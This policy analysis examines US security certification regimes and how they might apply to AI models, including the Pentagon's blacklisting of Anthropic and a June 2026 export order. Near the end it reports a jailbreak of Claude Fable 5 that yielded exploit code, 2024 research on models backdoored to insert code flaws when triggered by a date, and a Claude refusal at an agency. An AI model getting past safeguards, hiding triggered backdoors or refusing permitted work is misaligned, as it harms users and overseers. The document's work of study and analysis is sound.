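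Congress wrote FedRAMP into law in December 2022. The law replaced the joint board with a new one and required agencies to presume that a service with FedRAMP approval was secure enough, so they would have less reason to repeat the review. The change stranded some providers, which FedRAMP (2025) described as "abandoned" by the old board in its account of fiscal year 2025. FedRAMP also said that by December 2024 clearing the backlog had become its overriding priority.

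FedRAMP then sped up. It approved 114 services in the first half of 2025, compared with 49 in all of 2024, and the time for an approval fell from more than a year to about five weeks, according to GovWhitePapers. The program did this despite losing staff and half its budget. FedRAMP had moved nearly all its people to the backlog, which is a more likely explanation for most of the approvals than FedRAMP 20x, the redesign that GovWhitePapers credited. The redesign was only a pilot at the time.

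Under 20x, companies supply more automated evidence about how their systems are running and write fewer long documents. The program opened to general applications in August 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP also issued rules requiring companies under both its new and old processes to report quarterly and give notice of significant changes. These rules become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027, with some grace periods. FedRAMP will stop taking applications under the old process in June 2027 and end existing approvals under it in December 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*.

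### Software attestation

In 2020, Russian intelligence broke into at least nine federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software. The updates carried SolarWinds' genuine digital signature because the attackers had got into the system the company used to build its software. Certifying an earlier version of the software as secure would not have prevented this. Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 therefore tried to change how suppliers develop software. It also created a board to review major cyber incidents.

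NIST published its Secure Software Development Framework in February 2022. That September, OMB told agencies to obtain signed attestations from software producers that they followed key practices from the framework. CISA didn't finish the common form for these attestations until March 2024. On it, a company's chief executive, or someone authorized to act for the company, had to attest that the company protected the computers on which it built software, kept track of where its code came from and checked the code for flaws. A company that couldn't sign could instead give the agency a plan for fixing the gaps.

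Agencies had to collect the forms for critical software by June 2024, about three years after the order, and for other software by September. Companies could use an outside assessor but didn't have to, and nobody routinely checked what they signed.

Biden tried to fix this in an order of 16 January 2025, four days before he left office. It called for contract rules requiring companies to send CISA evidence along with their attestations, and for CISA to verify some of the attestations. Trump removed these provisions in June 2025, before the FAR Council had turned them into a clause. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry saw the removal as a sign that the new administration disliked the attestation.

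OMB ended the government-wide requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, OMB director Russell Vought (2026) rescinded the 2022 memorandum and its 2023 update, which he said had imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". He also objected that the old policy neglected insecure hardware.

His memorandum left several pieces in place:

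- Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware.
- They must have their own policies for checking that these are secure, suited to their risks.
- They may keep using CISA's form, but do not have to.
- They may write contracts that require a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, on request.

NIST's guideline also remains available, and Trump told NIST in June 2025 to update it. Order 14028 is still in force, as amended.

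Vought was right that the attestation was unproven, since the government had not published evidence that it prevented break-ins. But the requirement had applied for only 19 months, and he offered no evidence in his memorandum that agency-by-agency policies would work better. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes a move away from a standardized, government-wide approach. This could increase the burden on suppliers, because a company that sells the same program to 20 agencies could previously give them all one form and may now have to meet 20 different sets of terms.

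### Certification of defense contractors

The Defense Department also worries about its suppliers' computers because they hold weapon drawings and other sensitive unclassified information. In June 2015 NIST published SP 800-171, a guideline for protecting such information outside government. The department added a contract clause requiring contractors to follow the guideline by the end of 2017. The version the department now uses has 110 requirements, such as limiting who can log in and keeping records of their activity.

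For several years the department mostly trusted contractors to report accurately whether they met the requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that the contractors he examined had not consistently met them, even basic ones such as strong passwords. In late 2020 the department began requiring contractors to score themselves on a scale from -203 to 110, where 110 means full compliance. A 2022 survey of 300 contractors for the security company CyberSheath found that 87% had scores below 70. CyberSheath sells help with compliance, but the contractors had little reason to understate their scores.

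In 2020 the department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program under which outside assessors would check many contractors. The program had five levels, which the department cut to three in 2021 after complaints about cost. Writing the regulations took most of the next four years. In the first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, contractors had to assess themselves to qualify for applicable contracts. In the second, due a year later, many would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

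The department had taken years to write the CMMC rule, but on 13 July 2026 it suspended the second phase, four months before that phase was due. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* pointed out that earlier pauses had all come before CMMC entered contracts. On 3 September a senior purchasing official told contracting officers to remove the third-party requirement, a central part of the rule, from solicitations and existing contracts. He used a class deviation, a memorandum that lets a department depart from its purchasing regulations.

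The department blamed the cost, citing Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 for a small company that needed an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that could assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. These estimates suggest that a company assessing itself would still spend about two thirds as much. Much of that money presumably goes toward meeting the 110 requirements, which contractors had already promised to do by the end of 2017. Costs also vary widely. The head of a five-person company told Congress in November 2026 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, as MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported.

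There were also too few assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the program needed thousands and had around 100. PreVeil, a company that sells compliance software, counted about 1,600 certificates at the middle level by June 2026. The department had estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need one, or about 760 companies for each of the roughly 100 assessors.

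More than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments favored a pause and some reform. People who found the program painful were probably more likely to respond, so this doesn't show what most contractors think. The task force reviewing CMMC had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). It concluded that the government should mark sensitive information more clearly. If a factory receives 50 drawings and only two need protection, clear marking could let it secure a much smaller part of its network.

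The suspension was still in force in mid-November. Contractors must continue to assess themselves and follow the contract clause, and the department carries out some assessments of its own. The department therefore again relies mainly on self-assessments, which had worked poorly before, although the contractual requirement to complete them is now stronger.

### Penalties for false statements

A contractor that makes false statements about its security can be sued under the False Claims Act, a Civil War-era law against cheating the government. The company may owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each false claim. It can be liable without intending fraud if it ignored obvious signs that its statement was untrue, but an honest mistake is not enough. The false statement must also be material, meaning important enough to affect the government's decision to pay.

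A contractor that meets 70 of the 110 requirements and reports this accurately might lose a contract, but it has not made a false statement. If it instead reports that it meets all 110 and then sends invoices under a contract that requires them, each invoice could count as a false claim.

The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually between 15% and 30%. Employees are important to enforcement because they often know when a contractor's statement is false. In 2021, the Justice Department started an initiative to use the act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

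Its largest settlement under that initiative came on 3 November 2026, according to Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026). ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, which supply the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA, agreed to pay $13 million after a whistleblower sued. The government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 the companies had lacked required security plans, left controls unfinished and failed to submit accurate assessments. It also alleged they stored sensitive documents with a cloud company without making sure it met a standard equivalent to FedRAMP's. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) noted that the government did not allege a breach. The companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

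With third-party assessments suspended, this liability has become the main outside pressure on contractors to report honestly. Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* advised them to prepare a self-assessment as carefully as they would for an outside assessor. But lawsuits are slow, and a company whose employees stay quiet may never face one. The ILC allegations went back almost nine years by the time of the settlement.

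### What made the requirements enforceable

| Requirement | First document | When it became enforceable | Who checks | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book, class C2 | August 1983 | 1992, after 9 years | NSA's center | Replaced by the Common Criteria |
| FIPS 140 | January 1994 | Mid-1997, after 3½ years | A private laboratory, then government reviewers | In force |
| FedRAMP | December 2011 | June 2014, after 2½ years | A private assessor, then an agency or board | In force, partway through a redesign |
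| Software attestation | May 2021 | June 2024, after 3 years | Usually only the supplier | Optional for each agency |
| CMMC | June 2015, when NIST published SP 800-171 | November 2025, after more than 10 years, for self-assessment | The contractor and some government teams | Third-party stage suspended |

The Defense Department had enforced SP 800-171 through its earlier clause since the end of 2017, so the last row measures the time until companies needed a self-assessment to win a contract.

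An enforceable requirement needs a standard that different inspectors would apply similarly. It also needs someone with the time and money to check, a contract clause or purchasing rule that makes the result matter, and a penalty for lying about it. FIPS 140 comes closest to having all of these. The Orange Book's standard was too open to interpretation, and no one regularly checked the software attestation. FedRAMP had a standard and assessors from the start, but agencies could ignore it for years because OMB didn't monitor them closely.

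Using private laboratories lets the government examine more products without hiring many more people. It also creates a conflict of interest, since the company whose product is being tested pays the laboratory and can choose another next time. Accreditation and government review of the results reduce this risk, but the review can become a bottleneck, as it did with FIPS 140. CMMC had too few private assessors for the number of companies that needed one.

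The type of legal instrument also affected how easily officials could undo a requirement. OMB was able to end the attestation requirement with a two-page memorandum because another memorandum had created it. Officials can redesign FedRAMP, but they can't abolish it by memorandum while its statute is in force. Congress gave that 2022 statute a five-year life, so it will lapse in December 2027 unless renewed. A formal regulation gave CMMC less protection than one might expect, since the department could suspend the program's most demanding part without first rewriting the rule.

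CAISI's examinations of AI models have only some of these features. CAISI employs people who can run the tests, but there is no official passing mark for a cyber score, and CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. A requirement would have to specify which scores are acceptable for each use. An agency that hires a company to search for software flaws might want a model with a high hacking score, while another agency might consider a model with the same score too dangerous to use as an office assistant.

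### Certifying a model that keeps changing

Traditional certification depends on the product staying the same. A FIPS 140 certificate, for example, applies only to particular versions of a module. If the company fixes a flaw, the new version may need further review before the certificate covers it. An agency may then have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a fixed one without a certificate. In January 2025, FedRAMP eased this problem for cloud companies by letting them run updated versions of validated modules before the updates had finished validation.

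AI developers can change their products much more often. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by July CAISI was testing Opus 4.8. A developer can also change a model's instructions, its tools or the software that screens its answers without changing the model's name. Any of these changes can affect how well the model hacks or how readily it helps an attacker.

Suppose a developer updates a model every four weeks and an agency needs six weeks to test each version. The agency can wait for the results and always be one or two versions behind, or install each update at once and always use an untested version. Waiting would be especially harmful if an update fixed a flaw that let attackers hijack the model, because they might learn about the flaw before the agency installed the fix.

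Faster testing would help, but a model is also harder to retest than an encryption module. Engineers can rerun a cipher's standard tests after a change and expect the same answers. There is no complete list of correct answers for a model, and further training on one subject can change its behavior on another. A retrained model can get the same score as before on 500 test tasks and still have learned an attack that none of them covers.

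One option is to retest only after important changes. The rule would have to define which changes are important, and a threshold based only on computing power would miss some of them. Another option is to run unannounced tests on a sample of the versions in use. The developer would know that any version might be tested, but a dangerous one could still go untested for weeks.

The government could also examine how a company develops its models, as it did with the software attestation. A developer might promise to run a fixed set of hacking tests before every update and keep the results for inspectors. This promise would still apply after the model changed, and a false statement about it could make the developer liable under the False Claims Act. A promise about the model itself would be harder to keep. If a developer certified in January that its model refused to write attack software, a new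 way around its safeguards could make the statement wrong by March. Its lawyers would probably insist on limiting the statement to one version and one date.

Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, has criticized CMMC on similar grounds. She called compliance a "point in time check" and wants the program to be more dynamic, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is a problem even without AI, because computer networks also change often.

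FedRAMP's new rules are probably the closest existing match for AI models, because they combine regular reports with notice of significant changes. But FedRAMP examines how a company protects and operates its service. A FedRAMP report could show that an AI developer controls access to its servers and fixes flaws promptly, without showing whether a recent update made the model better at breaking into other people's networks.

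## AI contract terms, supplier bans and export limits

No government-wide purchasing rule makes a sale depend on a model's result in a CAISI or NSA test. Federal officials have banned AI suppliers from government systems, and in June 2026 a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to take two models off the market for nineteen days. No public record shows that a government test prompted any of these decisions. Officials cited who controlled a supplier, what its contract allowed or, in one case, a report by another company.

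### What the purchasing rules ask for

OMB issued its two main AI memoranda on 3 April 2025. The first, M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI and sets its strictest rules for "high-impact" systems, whose output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, assessing their effects and monitoring them. They must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver. The tests concern the agency's own task, so an office that uses a model to sort disability claims must check how often it sorts them wrongly, but doesn't have to test whether the model can carry out cyberattacks.

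The second memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing and applies to solicitations issued since about October 2025. OMB told agencies to write contracts that specify who owns the data, forbid suppliers from training public models on nonpublic government data without consent, and preserve the agency's right to test a product after buying it. Under the memorandum, agencies should also prefer American AI. Neither memorandum covers national security systems.

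In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". OMB issued its guidance, M-26-04, that December and gave agencies until March 2026 to change their purchasing procedures. A supplier must at least provide its acceptable use policy, documents describing the model and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies can ask for more, including how the company evaluated its model. Contracts must also treat compliance as material to payment, which would help the government in a False Claims Act case.

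GSA proposed the most far-reaching terms in a draft contract clause in March 2026. A company selling AI through GSA's schedules, the standing contracts that any agency can use, would have to supply American AI systems, report incidents within 72 hours and let the government use the product for any lawful purpose. The product would not be allowed to refuse a request because of the supplier's own policies. GSA extended the comment period into April and postponed the clause. It is unclear whether any contracts now include a final version.

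| Rule | Main demands on the supplier | CAISI or NSA results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMB's M-25-21 and M-25-22, April 2025 | Protect government data and let the agency test the product for its intended use | Not required | In force, with no known replacement |
| Order 14319, July 2025, and OMB's M-26-04, December 2025 | Provide documents about the model and accept contract terms on bias | Not required | In force since agencies' March 2026 deadline |
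| Defense Department memorandum, January 2026 | Allow any lawful use | Not required | The department still insisted on this in November 2026 |
| GSA's draft clause, March 2026 | Supply American AI and allow any lawful use | Not required | Unclear whether GSA has adopted a final version |

The closest link between CAISI and purchasing is still the March 2026 agreement with GSA that Edwards reported. An agency could also require testing in its own solicitation. But CAISI normally reports its results to developers in confidence, so a purchasing officer would need a way to see them before relying on them.

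### Kaspersky, Huawei and the ban by name

The government usually excludes a supplier because of who might control it. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to look for software from the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky within 30 days and start removing it within 90. Antivirus software can read nearly every file on a computer, and officials feared that Russian intelligence could compel the company to help it. They published no test showing a back door, but their argument did not depend on one, since even ordinary antivirus software would be dangerous if a hostile government could direct it.

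Congress wrote the ban into law in December 2017, and the FAR Council published a contract clause in June 2018, nine months after the directive. Kaspersky argued in court that Congress had unconstitutionally punished it by name. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals disagreed in November 2018, finding that Congress had acted to protect government computers. In 2024, the Commerce Department banned the sale of Kaspersky's software to anyone in the United States.

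The House Intelligence Committee warned about the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, and in 2018 Congress passed a ban on both as section 889 of the annual defense act. From August 2019, agencies could not buy the companies' equipment. From August 2020, they also could not contract with a company that used it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even in work unrelated to the contract. A furniture maker that sold chairs to the Army might have had to replace any Huawei or ZTE network equipment in its warehouse.

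Britain first tried testing Huawei's products, which a dedicated center overseen by British intelligence examined from 2010. By 2019 the center had found serious engineering defects, which officials did not blame on the Chinese state. Britain still ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks in 2020, after American export controls had cut the company off from the chips it used. Officials learned a good deal about the quality of the code from the center's work, but couldn't learn from it what Huawei might do under pressure from Beijing.

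Congress tried to make exclusion more systematic with the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, in which OMB, GSA, Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and the intelligence agencies share information about risky suppliers. The council recommends exclusion orders, which the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

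The first order came after almost seven years, in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and security software, from intelligence agencies' purchases. The public notice did not detail the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone tested the products.

The same 2018 act lets a department head exclude a supplier from that department's purchases without going through the council. The Defense Department used this power against Anthropic.

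### DeepSeek: the bans came before the examination

CAISI published its critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In December, Congress told the Defense Department to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and to keep contractors from using that AI in their work for the department. The timing alone does not show that the evaluation led to the ban.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek is unlikely to have prompted the federal restrictions on it, because agencies began restricting it before the results came out. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within about two weeks, the Navy had told its personnel not to use DeepSeek, NASA had blocked it and the Pentagon had started blocking it. In February, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it from government devices. In March, bureaus of the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, told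 staff not to use it. CAISI published its results six months later.

The early bans were mostly about data. DeepSeek's app sent users' questions to servers in China, where the government can demand access to them, and in January security researchers had found one of the company's databases open to the internet. CAISI tested downloaded copies of the models, so its tests did not address where the app sent data, and good results would not have weakened the objection to the app.

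The evaluation may have made the December provision easier to pass, but proposals for a ban were already ten months old by then. The evaluation also gave officials a reason to avoid downloaded copies, which the argument about Chinese servers doesn't cover. By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed the bills covering the whole government.

### How the Defense Department came to blacklist Anthropic

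Anthropic is an American company that the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) had vetted. The department's security agency cleared the company for Top Secret work after an 18-month review. Anthropic's model, Claude, received FedRAMP approval at the highest level for unclassified data in June 2025. The next month, the department signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found no record that the department had identified a supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

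The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions. The company dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI made possible. The restrictions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude.

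On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was both too risky to use and too important to do without.

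Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump posted an instruction to every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) pointed out that neither man cited a legal authority. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi the same day, and Treasury, State, Homeland Security and other agencies cut off access over the following week.

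Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum dated 2 March from Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said the two sides were "very close".

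### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that Hegseth had used two laws and that it had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The laws define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress enacted with foreign attackers in mind, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the 2018 act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

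In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. That section did not let Hegseth forbid contractors to do unrelated business with the company. Congress had imposed a restriction of roughly that breadth on Huawei, but by statute. Judge Lin left the department free to stop buying Claude.

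In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The majority's main point was that section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because the company trains Claude to decline certain tasks, the department could reasonably fear that a future version would decline something the military needed. The judges cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions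 at one agency and Anthropic's alleged objection to a planned operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading avoids a problem with the majority's, which is that the word "manipulate" could cover a lot of ordinary product design if motive doesn't matter. Nearly every software supplier limits how customers may use its product.

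Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. The government had separately appealed Judge Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit.

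For now, both rulings remain in effect. The Defense Department can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors relying on Claude face legal risk and disruption until Anthropic prevails.

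### Whether testing could have answered the department's worry

Michael's memorandum was mostly about what Anthropic might do to the model. The government later dropped its claim that the company could interfere with Claude after delivery, because Anthropic showed that it has no access to the copies the military runs. A delivered model also stays the same until someone replaces it, so the remaining concern was that Anthropic could deliver a new version with unwanted behavior trained into it.

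A customer can test for this, at least in part. The Defense Department and its cloud suppliers evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. Judge Lin noted that the government's record contained no discussion of this testing or explanation of why it would miss a problem. Michael wrote that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" but cited no evaluation that had found any.

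Testing wouldn't have settled the matter completely. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it. The department could therefore reasonably argue that a clean test doesn't prove a model is safe, but this is true of every developer's models. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than the others, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic.

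### The policy argument

The Pentagon's best policy argument is that commanders need to know the tools they plan around will work. Hegseth did not want a supplier to have a veto over military decisions. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the department could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to its restrictions. That would work poorly during a missile attack. In a CNBC interview reported by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael added that the department's suppliers largely make weapons, so a model they can't use for weapons development is a risk to its supply chain.

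This also helps explain why cancelling Anthropic's contract might not have been enough for him. Another contractor could still have built Claude into a system it sold to the military. The designation prevents this because it also applies to subcontractors. But an ordinary contract term could have done the same without declaring Anthropic a security risk.

In October, seventeen former national security officials filed a brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that Hegseth had decided first and found reasons afterwards, and they feared that developers would build fewer safeguards if the Pentagon could blacklist companies over safeguards it disliked, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The signers included officials from both parties, though many had worked for Democratic presidents. A Trump-aligned think tank filed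 a brief supporting the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI, Foretek reported.

### The agencies that kept using Claude

Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported in June that NSA had kept working with Anthropic, although the agency is part of the department that had blacklisted the company. Anthropic submitted news reports from April to Judge Lin saying that NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos and that OMB was preparing to let other agencies use it. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, wrote that the military also used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the contract talks had collapsed.

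Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws. But the March decision covered all of Anthropic's products, although a department can sensibly use one product for defense while banning another from weapons systems. Judge Lin also noted that the government had given no evidence explaining why it would collaborate with a supposed saboteur. NSA's use of Mythos suggests that at least some officials found the model valuable enough to accept whatever risk they saw in the company.

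### The June export restriction

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, while a few trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either version. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it included Anthropic employees who weren't citizens, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

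The restriction took effect at once. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so to comply it shut off both models for everyone, including American citizens. Officials had not ordered a complete shutdown.

**The legal basis.** The order does not appear to be public, but Digital Applied (2026), a technology vendor's blog, identified it as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell one company that it needs a license for a particular product, without first writing a rule for everyone. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's later statement fits this description. In the part quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he withdrew "the controls in the June 12 letter" and said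 exports of the models no longer required a license. He also mentioned "deemed exports", which occur when someone in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national.

A company could have contested this on the grounds that Fable 5's users never receive the model. They send questions to a server and get answers back. The bureau advised cloud companies more than fifteen years ago that providing computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. It is unclear whether that advice protects a service that can write attack software, and no court appears to have ruled on the June order.

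**The role of testing.** According to Anthropic, the trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the exploit code. If this is right, the report showed a gap in the safeguards but no dangerous ability that attackers couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own analysis. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* noted that the company also complained at the time that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

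There is no public evidence that a CAISI or NSA test led to the order. CAISI's tests are mentioned only in the account of how the order ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and said CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, its findings would have been a reason not to impose the order.

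Financial Express (2026), citing the news agency UPI, instead gave the cause as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic's version is more convincing because it identifies a specific report and because Lutnick also cited "diversion risks" in his statement, the danger that the models would reach the wrong people. Bad relations with the Pentagon may have made officials quicker to act, but no evidence of that has come out.

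Commerce let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised designated agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests. Anthropic described these commitments as partly a continuation of existing work.

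Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Trump's order four weeks earlier did not create a licensing requirement, although it left existing export powers unchanged. A company reading Lutnick's post could still reasonably conclude that some models now need approval.

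### Volunteering to a government that can say no

A developer deciding whether to let CAISI test a model has to consider what else the government might do with the result, because CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security are both part of the Commerce Department. The developer could quietly fix a jailbreak like Amazon's if CAISI found it before release, but after release the bureau might treat the finding as grounds for another letter. The public descriptions of CAISI's agreements do not rule this out.

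Refusing testing wouldn't protect a developer much, however. Amazon's researchers needed no agreement with the government to examine a model already on sale, and anyone else can do the same. A developer that has worked with CAISI at least has a federal agency that knows its safeguards and can vouch for them. The June episode therefore gives companies a reason to cooperate before release, though they might reasonably want written limits on how officials use what they learn.

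Anthropic's commitments at the end of June were less clearly voluntary, because its newest models were offline while it negotiated. Noqta (2026), a small technology site, reported that Lutnick warned in his letter that he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises. OpenAI, which had just seen Commerce impose controls on a competitor, faced milder pressure when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as DW reported.

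Federal departments also want different things from the same safeguards. Commerce restricted Fable 5 because someone had bypassed its refusals. The D.C. Circuit counted an earlier refusal, apparently one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as evidence that Claude was unreliable. According to Judge Lin, that agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem after learning of it. A high refusal rate in a government test could therefore help a developer with export officials and hurt it with the Pentagon. Developers can partly solve this by making separate versions for government users, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but each version needs its own tests.

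Anthropic does not object to the government having the power to block a release. In a statement quoted by XPR Media's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), the company asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a process, Commerce would presumably have had to show Anthropic its evidence in June and explain why it issued the order over a flaw that weaker models could also find.

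## How examination leads to reporting duties and incident reviews

A developer sees its own test results before anyone else, and it may be the only party that can tell that one of its agents caused a break-in. The government could require developers to report on their models' training and tests, report security incidents, and cooperate with investigators. Biden required developers to report on their models, but Trump ended that requirement. Congress passed an incident reporting law in 2022, but the main rule under it was still awaiting White House approval in November 2026. The board that reviewed major cyber incidents could not make anyone cooperate, and the Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

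### Reports on training and tests

In Order 14110, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing the most powerful models or intended to. They had to report:

- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it from theft and tampering;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether the model could find and exploit software flaws.

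Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information to study, among other things, whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department had long used this power to survey industries such as shipbuilding. A company that willfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible can be imprisoned for up to a year.

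In late January 2024 the White House announced that officials had used the act to compel developers to report, and Commerce later called this a pilot survey. The act restricts publication of confidential answers, and the government did not publish the companies' reports. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials learned anything the companies had not already made public.

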